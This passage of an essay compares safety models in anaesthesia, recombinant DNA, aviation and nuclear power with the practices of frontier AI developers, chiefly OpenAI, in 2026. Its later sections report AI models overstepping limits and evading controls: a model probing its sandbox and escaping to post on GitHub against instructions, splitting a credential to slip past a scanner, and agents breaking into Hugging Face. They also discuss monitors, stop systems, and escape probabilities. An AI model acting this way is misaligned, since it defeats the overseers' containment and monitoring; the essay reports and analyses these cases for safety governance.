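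Pierce's figures for another Massachusetts insurer are harder to attribute to chance. The insurer received 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the eighteen months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Harvard's premiums also fell, by a third in 1989 alone and, according to Eichhorn, by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. Nationally, one large insurer found that anaesthesia still accounted for 3.5 per cent of malpractice claims, as it had in a study of the 1970s, but that its share of the cost had fallen from about 11 to 3.6 per cent. This suggests that the claims were for less serious injuries.

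Anaesthesia had clearly become safer, though not necessarily because of the standards. Pierce, who as the ASA's president had set up the committee that wrote them, credits them with much of the improvement but concedes that others pointed to better training, better-qualified practitioners and more attention to risk in general. Cohen, Duncan and colleagues found in *A survey of 112,000 anaesthetics at one teaching hospital (1975-83)* that monitoring there had already increased by 1979–83, before the Harvard and ASA standards existed. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates of about 5,000 American deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the 1970s and half as many in the 1980s. The second estimate dates from 1985, so it can't reflect national standards adopted the following year.

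A randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 surgical patients found no difference in deaths or complications, although the devices detected more episodes of low oxygen. This is evidence against a large effect on common complications, but it is very little evidence about the rare catastrophes that the standards were meant to prevent. At a rate of one accident in 75,000, a trial of this size would have had, on average, about a quarter of one accident even if nobody had used an oximeter.

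### Does anaesthesia refute the claim about local action?

Amalberti says one hospital or company cannot adopt a new safety model by itself, but the Harvard hospitals seem to have come close to doing so. They replaced each anaesthetist's personal routine with a mandatory common one before any national body told them to.

The anaesthetists had an advantage that Amalberti's French surgeon lacks. A patient who is told to wait can find another surgeon, but patients rarely choose their anaesthetist and are unlikely to go elsewhere to find one who leaves the room. Careful anaesthetists therefore lost no business, and the hospitals kept any savings on insurance. The claim about local action is sound where outsiders penalise an organisation for being careful, but in anaesthesia they rewarded it.

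It is less clear that the safety model changed. The standards did affect who could delay an operation. Gravenstein predicted that anaesthetists would, for the first time, sometimes refuse to start a case until someone had repaired a monitor. But no outside supervisor gained the power to stop an operation. Islam and Auerbach say that American law did not make monitoring mandatory, and the ASA stated that its standards preserved the anaesthetist's judgement.

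Amalberti already puts operating theatres under the high-reliability model, and the new standards fit it well. On a generous reading, one specialty moved from relying on individual craftsmen to trained people with a shared routine. The rest of the hospital did not follow, so the sector as a whole did not change its model. The case does show that a new way of working can start in a few hospitals and become a national norm within two years.

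The anaesthesia case also doesn't contradict the claim that a switch needs an event that affects a whole profession and its economy, since the malpractice crisis affected every American anaesthetist's income. But the crisis was a decade of rising costs rather than an event in the ordinary sense. If Amalberti would count it, the term "changeover event" covers slow economic pressure as well as disasters.

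### Recombinant DNA: restrictions before any harm

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. After a conference in June 1973, the biologists Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll raised the concern in a public letter, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg of Stanford University to lead a committee on it.

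The committee met in April 1974. The encyclopaedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists its three recommendations: a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write safety guidelines, and an international meeting. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, which, according to Time's *Doomsday*, covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

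The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The participants decided, though not unanimously, to resume research under strict conditions. They matched the level of containment to the estimated hazard: a riskier experiment needed a more secure laboratory and bacteria less able to survive outside it. They also agreed to postpone a few experiments. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in July 1976.

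Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of change without a prior accident. The hazard was hypothetical, and the people who raised it were the ones who would have to stop work.

The guidelines also changed who could refuse permission for an experiment. Before them, the head of a laboratory decided which experiments were safe. Afterwards, universities had to set up biosafety committees to review proposals, some experiments needed the NIH's approval, and the NIH could withdraw a university's funding for breaking the rules. It had this power because it was the main funder of American biomedical research. The power did not extend to private companies, which complied voluntarily.

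Scientists also had reason to fear that legislators would impose stricter limits. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977. None passed, and opponents used the NIH system as one of their main arguments.

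But the example is weaker evidence about mature industries. Gene splicing was only a few years old and was done in only a few laboratories, most of whose leaders knew one another. They were creating a safety model more than replacing one, and few people's livelihoods depended on the banned experiments. Commercial interest was already growing, however. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the technique's inventors helped to found the company Genentech in 1976. A moratorium would probably have been much harder to agree on five years later.

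The other weakness is that many of the strict rules did not last. From 1978 the NIH repeatedly relaxed them as biologists came to think the original fears were exaggerated, and within a few years most experiments no longer needed its approval. The local committees still exist, so part of the new arrangement has lasted.

No one can establish whether the guidelines made anyone safer. There was no known outbreak from recombinant DNA before 1976, and there has been none since. We would expect that record if the precautions worked, but also if they were never needed.

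### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

American aviation had almost no federal rules in the early 1920s. Anyone could build an aeroplane, sell rides in it and fly it over a town. Much of the flying public's experience came from barnstormers, travelling pilots who performed stunts and took paying passengers. The industry's *Aircraft Year Book* attributed 66 per cent of 1924's fatal accidents to them.

Manufacturers and would-be airlines wanted fewer crashes because crashes were bad for business. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a short history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes people with commercial interests in air transport pushing the government to set safety standards. They believed that aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal action. Passengers, investors and insurers could not easily tell a careful company from a reckless one, so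 every crash hurt both kinds of company.

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA, the act empowered the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. It also required him to establish and maintain airways and navigation aids, so the industry received public investment along with regulation.

This was a real change by the test of who can refuse, because a federal official could now keep an unfit pilot or aircraft out of commercial flying throughout the country. The power has lasted a century and grown into the system that Amalberti uses as his model of ultra-safe work.

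It is more doubtful that the change had no trigger. In September 1925 a storm broke up the navy airship *Shenandoah* over Ohio and killed 14 of the crew. Colonel Billy Mitchell, an army airman, publicly accused the military leadership of criminal negligence, and within days Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation. The board dealt mainly with military flying, but it also recommended federal regulation of civil aviation. Congress had been discussing such bills for several years, so the crash probably hastened the law rather than causing it, though a historian could still accurately begin the account with the crash.

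Commercial interest was enough to create a regulator but apparently not to make it strong, since later reforms followed crashes. After an airliner accident in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting, Congress investigated the regulator and in 1938 moved its work to a new agency. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency with control over all civil and military use of the airspace.

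The act's effect on safety is hard to measure. American airlines carried only a few thousand passengers in 1926, so there is no useful accident rate from before the law. Aircraft, engines and radio navigation also improved quickly in the following decade.

As with recombinant DNA, companies were still building their industry and had little to give up. Barnstormers lost the most, and they had no trade association to defend them. Established companies gained from rules that their cheapest competitors could not meet.

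### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. The clean-up took fourteen years and cost about a billion dollars. Orders for new American reactors had already been falling, and they stopped after the accident.

The accident also showed how little the plants learned from one another. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered because the reactor was running at low power. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

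In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and govern. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known history of INPO, takes its title from the companies' discovery that a serious accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards.

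INPO's inspections resemble demanding peer review. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends two weeks watching people work and reviewing the data. It then reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the managers must reply in writing with how they will address the weaknesses. The visitors are hard to mislead because they run similar plants, and they take what they have seen back to their own employers.

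Between visits, INPO tracks each plant's data. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes indicators based on component performance, the plant's power history and the number of events. A plant with three units can compare the units with one another, and a company's head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

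INPO also grades each plant. Each year it holds a conference for the chief executives, who see one another's grades in a closed session. Many of them run large companies in which the nuclear plant is one business among several, and they might not read a technical report about it, but they notice when their peers learn that their plant is near the bottom. INPO keeps the grades from the public, which probably makes its inspectors franker but prevents outsiders from checking the grades.

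Insurance gives the grades financial consequences. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages from an accident at one plant exceed its own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute. Jack Devanney, a blogger who harshly criticizes the official regulator, says the utilities realized only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another. He also says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's *Our Partners* list includes Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants, decontamination and the cost of interrupted supply. It is owned by the utilities it insures, so they all pay for a badly run plant.

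INPO cannot fine a utility or shut its plant, but it is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can. INPO's board consists of utility executives. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that an advisory council of 9 to 15 members, mainly from outside the nuclear industry, offers other points of view but does not govern. INPO and the NRC work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

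At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO had little effect until the regulator acted. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the utility's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's president resigned.

Critics thought the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If he was right, this also weakened INPO, because a utility that did not fear the NRC had less reason to listen to INPO.

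### Did American nuclear plants become safer?

American reactors certainly ran better. They produced about 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. On the industry's own indicators, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the 1990s. An emergency shutdown shows that a safeguard worked, but also that something went wrong, and it puts stress on the plant, so fewer shutdowns are generally a good sign.

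INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. All the utilities joined, so there is no comparison group. The NRC imposed many new requirements in the same years, including better control rooms, simulator training and inspectors based permanently at each plant. Many reactors were new in 1980 and had early faults that their owners would have fixed anyway. Several poor performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry average.

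Financial incentives also played a part. In the late 1990s, many states stopped guaranteeing utilities a return on their costs, so a plant earned money only when it ran. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that this deregulation and the accompanying sale of plants to specialised companies raised operating performance by about 10 per cent.

Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because the easiest way to raise it in the short run is to put off a shutdown. In late 2001 the owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the NRC to let the plant run several weeks past the date by which the agency wanted an inspection. When workers inspected the reactor lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through its thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

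The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. POGO's report cites an NRC estimate of about a 50-50 chance of another severe American accident within twenty years. None has happened in the thirty years since the report came out. Even if the estimate was right and the risk never fell, the chance of thirty years without such an accident was 0.5^(30/20), or about 35 per cent.

The reform after Three Mile Island changed how plants trained their staff and used one another's experience, two of the features that distinguish Amalberti's models. It did not change who could stop a reactor, since the NRC already had that power before the accident and INPO never acquired it. The reform was therefore closer to a large incremental improvement than to a change of safety model.

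The case also supports part of Amalberti's theory. The accident did little physical harm to the public but threatened every company that owned a reactor, so it fits his definition of a changeover event better than many deadlier accidents do. An earlier fire frightened the owners less, and they did not set up anything like INPO in response. It started in 1975 when a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled much of the emergency cooling.

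### What took the place of a disaster, and how often it was enough

| Case | Was there a trigger? | Who gained power to refuse or halt work? | Main pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anaesthesia, 1985–86 | Lawsuits and a television programme, no single accident | Anaesthetists, in practice; no regulator | Malpractice costs |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | No accident | Local committees and the NIH, for institutions it funded | Scientists' own concern, research funding, fear of legislation |
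| US aviation, 1926 | Many small crashes; an airship disaster hastened the law | A federal regulator | Companies' need for public confidence |
| US nuclear power, 1979 | An accident with no immediate deaths | Nobody new | Shared financial risk, backed by a regulator |

Only aviation clearly gave an outside body lasting power over the whole sector, and it did so before the industry was mature. Recombinant DNA research came next closest, but there the outside power covered most academic research rather than the whole field, and it shrank as the perceived danger did. Anaesthesia changed its daily practice thoroughly, but it is only one medical specialty. An industry can therefore come under a new safety model without a disaster, but none of these cases shows an established industry giving up its old model entirely.

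These cases also make the pressures involved look more effective than they usually are, because historians remember the cases where such pressures worked. The same pressures often failed elsewhere. American obstetricians and surgeons also faced very high malpractice premiums in the 1980s, but they did not adopt binding national rules of this kind. Anaesthetists were lucky that their accidents were easier to guard against. Eight of the eleven at Harvard happened because a patient did not get enough oxygen, which a few cheap precautions could detect, whereas difficult births and operations go wrong in many more ways.

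Peer inspection has been hard to copy, although INPO has inspired imitators and proposals for a similar institute for AI. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without independent inspectors. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a body like INPO, separate from their lobbying organisation, the American Petroleum Institute. In 2011 the companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the Institute. Oil companies compete for leases and guard their technical knowledge, while the nuclear utilities of 1979 mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. An oil company could also expect to survive a rival's disaster.

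Voluntary moratoriums also have a mixed record. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a moratorium on creating genetically edited babies, after the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first ones. Governments did not adopt the international framework the scientists proposed, though many countries already banned the practice. Berg's committee, by contrast, needed to persuade only a few dozen laboratories, most of which depended on the same kind of public funding.

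Nobody has counted how often high insurance costs, commercial self-interest or worried insiders have failed to change an industry. Such a count would be even harder to make than a count of disasters, which have dates and death tolls, because an industry that came under pressure and did not change may leave no record of it.

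## Which safety model do frontier AI developers follow, and what would another require?

Frontier AI developers do not fit neatly into any one of Amalberti's three safety models. He devised the scheme before companies were training today's general-purpose AI, and there seems to be no published attempt to apply it to these developers. They therefore have to be compared on the features that separate the models: who creates safety, who can stop work, how much the rules fix in advance, who inspects, and how people use incidents. Most of the evidence here comes from OpenAI, which described its practice on all of these in 2026.

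By these features, the developers fall between the ultra-adaptive and high-reliability models. Their own experts decide what to attempt and how much risk to accept, much as a trawler skipper does. During 2026, OpenAI added routines to its training work that resemble high-reliability practice. But developers in the United States and Europe don't need approval from an outside body to start a training run or release a model, so the sector lacks the central feature of the ultra-safe model.

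### What the frameworks fix in advance

A developer's main written commitments are in its frontier safety framework, which lists the model capabilities that trigger particular safeguards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developers promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. They also set out when inadequate safeguards would lead them to halt development. They kept the right to change these policies, and some have since loosened them.

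OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

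These rules set when OpenAI has to act, but they leave far more to the judgement of its own experts than an airline's engine-fire procedure leaves to the crew. The experts decide whether a model has reached a threshold, which safeguards are sufficient and which hazards the framework covers. In the 2025 revision, for example, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to its rules on model behaviour and political use.

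The framework also struggled to keep up with the technology. In August 2026, after OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company said it was rewriting the whole document, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A framework that needs rewriting after sixteen months is far from standardised, though in such a young field this is not evidence of carelessness.

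Laws have started to require such documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Company policy therefore still governs much of what happens in training.

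### Who can stop the work

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Other developers also kept such decisions in-house. According to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind relied on internal safety councils, and Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

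In 2026, OpenAI gave its staff more ways to stop work. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, the company expanded a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, and serious cases go to staff. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because people who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong.

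OpenAI also built a central stop system called Control Room. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. Output ends within 35 seconds of someone stopping a job. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* reports that output stops by default if Control Room itself fails. Another AI model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

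These are serious controls, and OpenAI has used its power to stop. It paused some training for two weeks in August and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its instructions.

In each of these cases, however, the decision to stop was OpenAI's own. The company has written that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the federal law OpenAI proposes would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate models and recommend safeguards but not block a release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand that a company restrict or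 withdraw a model, but only after the model is on the market. A British offshore platform, by contrast, could not operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

Inspection follows the same pattern. Four outside organisations, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, have joined OpenAI's internal reviewers. But they came by agreement with the company, and their published role is to assess and report.

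### How developers use incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an almost textbook high-reliability response, meant to handle the same situation better next time. The company had been testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then used the one it found to post the results on GitHub.

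In another exercise, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so that the complete credential never passed through the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks and built a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the misses minor. It then restored limited access. The replay is modest evidence, since OpenAI was assessing its own work on situations it already knew. But the company clearly learned from the failures and did not just blame whoever had set up the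 exercise.

OpenAI's response to later incidents was closer to the ultra-safe model, because it removed a dangerous condition instead of teaching people to cope with it. After the Hugging Face break-in and a September incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI disconnected the models it was training from the live internet.

OpenAI's general approach, which it calls iterative deployment, still relies on finding problems once a model is in use. The company releases a model to a limited group, watches what goes wrong, and improves the safeguards before widening access. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, resigned and criticised this approach in a letter in The Atlantic. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that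 AI developers need to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports. That would mean adopting what Amalberti calls the ultra-safe model.

"Ultra-adaptive" is an unfair description of much of the daily work at OpenAI, since companies like it write long safety reports and investigate their failures. The term better fits the decision about what to build next. Developers keep training systems whose abilities they cannot fully predict, and no procedure quite covers the result, which is Amalberti's plan C. Their position is also harder to defend than a skipper's, because a skipper is on the boat and shares the risk, while most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm have not accepted it.

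### Safety cases for training runs

Developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, link safety cases to the decision to deploy a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. In its 2024 sketches of possible arguments, Anthropic said a full case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

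In September 2026 OpenAI applied the idea to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automated, rewards it for doing well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

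The documentation has to cover three safeguards, each of which matters most if the one before it fails:

- **Alignment training** should make the model unlikely to misbehave. Staff and AI agents look for tasks that the model could "reward hack", meaning that it could score well by cheating, and repair them. They also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Graders must not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded or punished for its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it.
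- **Containment** should limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Staff use versions of the model from earlier in the run to attack the sandbox and the computers that host it, and then close the gaps.
- **Monitoring** should catch misbehaviour in time. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set period, the system pauses the run automatically. Staff also store records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them.

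The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of these measures. The rules for approving a run are at least as important. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague first looks for holes in the case for a run and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on a case if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate it, such as a security flaw. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings.

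This is a considerable advance on the Preparedness Framework, under which leaders could reject a safety recommendation. Now several people must agree to a run, and an unconvinced head of safety can block it alone. But they all work for the company that wants the model. British offshore operators have to wait for an outside decision, whereas OpenAI adopted the document without one, so it is an improvement within the current safety model rather than a change of model.

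The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI added *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards from training to public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff can give a model they use internally access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so at that stage OpenAI relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. OpenAI conceded that its safety cases will slow releases.

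Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks fully carrying out the September guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This is a good proposal because safer industries learn in the same way, as railways do from signals passed at danger.

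His other worry is that listing risks and answering them one by one cannot establish that the list is complete. The safety case for an oil platform has the same weakness, but the people listing the risks could draw on decades of fires and blowouts on similar platforms.

### What another model would change

OpenAI's guidelines already contain much of what a high-reliability model would require inside one company. The ultra-safe model would require a great deal more:

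| | High-reliability model | Ultra-safe model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a training run | The team, its critics and its managers agree on the hazards and on the conditions for stopping | An outside body accepts the safety case, or the run does not start |
| During the run | Anyone who sees a problem can pause the work without first winning an argument | The run stays within approved limits, and leaving them stops it automatically |
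| Unusual results | The team investigates and adapts, and tells everyone | The team stops and follows a set procedure, or asks for a new approval |
| Release | The company decides, after testing by people who do not answer to the product team | A regulator certifies each model for stated uses |
| After an incident | Staff learn to recognise and handle the situation | Every developer has to remove the condition that caused it |
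| Freedom lost | Managers can no longer overrule a safety stop to meet a deadline | Developers can no longer decide for themselves what to train or when to release it |

OpenAI has already reported some of the burdens of the measures in the high-reliability column. It estimated that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. It reported that stricter security had delayed frontier research and required substantial engineering work. In August, a significant number of its research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company also said that it had temporarily slowed scaling. These burdens are large, but OpenAI was still able to begin releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later.

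Nobody has estimated what adopting the practices in the ultra-safe column would cost, and the answer would depend heavily on how the rules were designed. Suppose a regulator took three months to review each AI model. If it reviewed several at once, a developer could still release as many models a year as before, each three months later. If the developer had to wait for the regulator to accept one model before starting to train the next, it could train fewer than four a year, because training also takes time. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so either rule would change its business considerably.

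An ultra-safe industry also needs limits that outsiders can measure, such as the wind speed and visibility limits airlines use. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

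Even so, the proposal is striking because it would restrict what the industry attempts, which is the sacrifice Amalberti and colleagues identified in the industries that became safest.

### Can AI use the safety practices of older industries?

People who worry about the same dangers disagree sharply about whether AI should adopt the practices common in other engineering fields. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that AI would "get there" by adopting them, and called their wholesale rejection one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later he urged researchers to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in various applications and how much error is tolerable.

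Steven Byrnes, a researcher who used to be a physicist at an engineering company, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that can do what highly capable people do. His colleagues at the company built parts for missile guidance and for a space probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part should do and in what conditions. They understood each part well enough to predict its performance, and they compared their predictions with test measurements, treating a mismatch as a sign that they had misunderstood something.

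Byrnes asks what the specification would be for an AGI that founded and ran a company as innovative as Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Jeff Bezos, could have specified what Amazon should do about cloud computing, because that business did not exist. Such an AGI would be valuable because it could do work that nobody could specify in advance.

Achiam's side could answer that a specification needs to list only what the AI must not do. Byrnes argues that a clever AI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is. An AI that reliably follows their spirit would need only the rule "don't do bad things". His argument is strong for a very capable AI that is looking for loopholes, but weaker for current models, which mostly do not look for them and often benefit from detailed guidance. A commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that developers already write long specifications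 and expand them as their models improve.

Byrnes regards the older practices as the minimum for making something work the first time in a new situation, but thinks nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even the desire to do so. He therefore disagrees with Achiam mostly about whether the practices can be applied now, and less about whether they would help.

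Another commenter suggested making AI very reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of hack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that works perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track but might fail completely at high speed in cold rain. The car's record on the track is good evidence of how it will perform elsewhere only if its designers understand it well enough to predict how rain will affect it.

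The term "high reliability" causes some confusion in this debate because Byrnes is writing about engineering a product, while the Berkeley researchers studied how organisations run hazardous operations. An aircraft carrier's crew needs to notice trouble early and have time to act, but it does not need a complete specification of every landing. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest against the ultra-safe model, which depends on a finite list of failures with a procedure for each. It is weaker against high-reliability practice, as long as staff can detect a problem and undo its effects. They could not do this if an AI acted too fast, or if its first serious failure were irreversible, which is the case that worries Byrnes most.

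Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that established safety science applies to AI despite its novelty. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two categories apart.) They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so a model that does well on tests can still be part of a dangerous system. They find familiar warning signs in AI companies, including constant haste, hostility to bad news and safety reviewers without a veto.

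They also caution against treating a safety culture as something managers can install. A culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but that decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money as a result. OpenAI's dissenting reports face a similar difficulty. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not genuine or the others saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, information, protection and some power over the decision. OpenAI requires an answer to the reports and gives them a way to reach people with vetoes, so they could have a real effect. One useful test would be how often a report changes or stops a run.

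The warning signs are less well established. Kroll and colleagues take them from famous failures such as Chernobyl and the *Challenger* shuttle, but haste or hostility to bad news may be just as common in organisations that never had a disaster. They also set aside hypothetical future AI, so they do not answer Byrnes. The paper's lessons apply most clearly to decisions that people at AI companies make today, such as whether to delay a launch because of a warning.

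### A hazard that acts and changes

The comparison with older industries is weakest on the hazard itself, because an AI model, unlike gas leaking from a pump, can look for ways past the controls. In one exercise, OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, and in a separate exercise it disguised a credential to get past a scanner. If each attempt to escape has a small chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that tries 1,000 times to get past a barrier that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 therefore has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. The real chance could be higher, because the model can learn from each failure.

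Computer security specialists have long dealt with intruders who adapt, so AI developers can learn from them as well as from the oil and aviation industries. But an intruder usually starts outside the systems it attacks, while a developer puts the AI inside its own systems and increasingly uses it to build and guard them.

Redundancy is also harder to achieve. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that developers run many copies of a model and could combine these unreliable copies into a reliable system. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 case in 1,000 and a second model checking it fails equally often. If their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 case in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as similar training, both fail together in about 1 case in 10,000, so the checker makes the system only ten times safer instead of a thousand times. At Hugging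 Face, hundreds of agents coordinated with one another, which is worse than failing for a shared reason.

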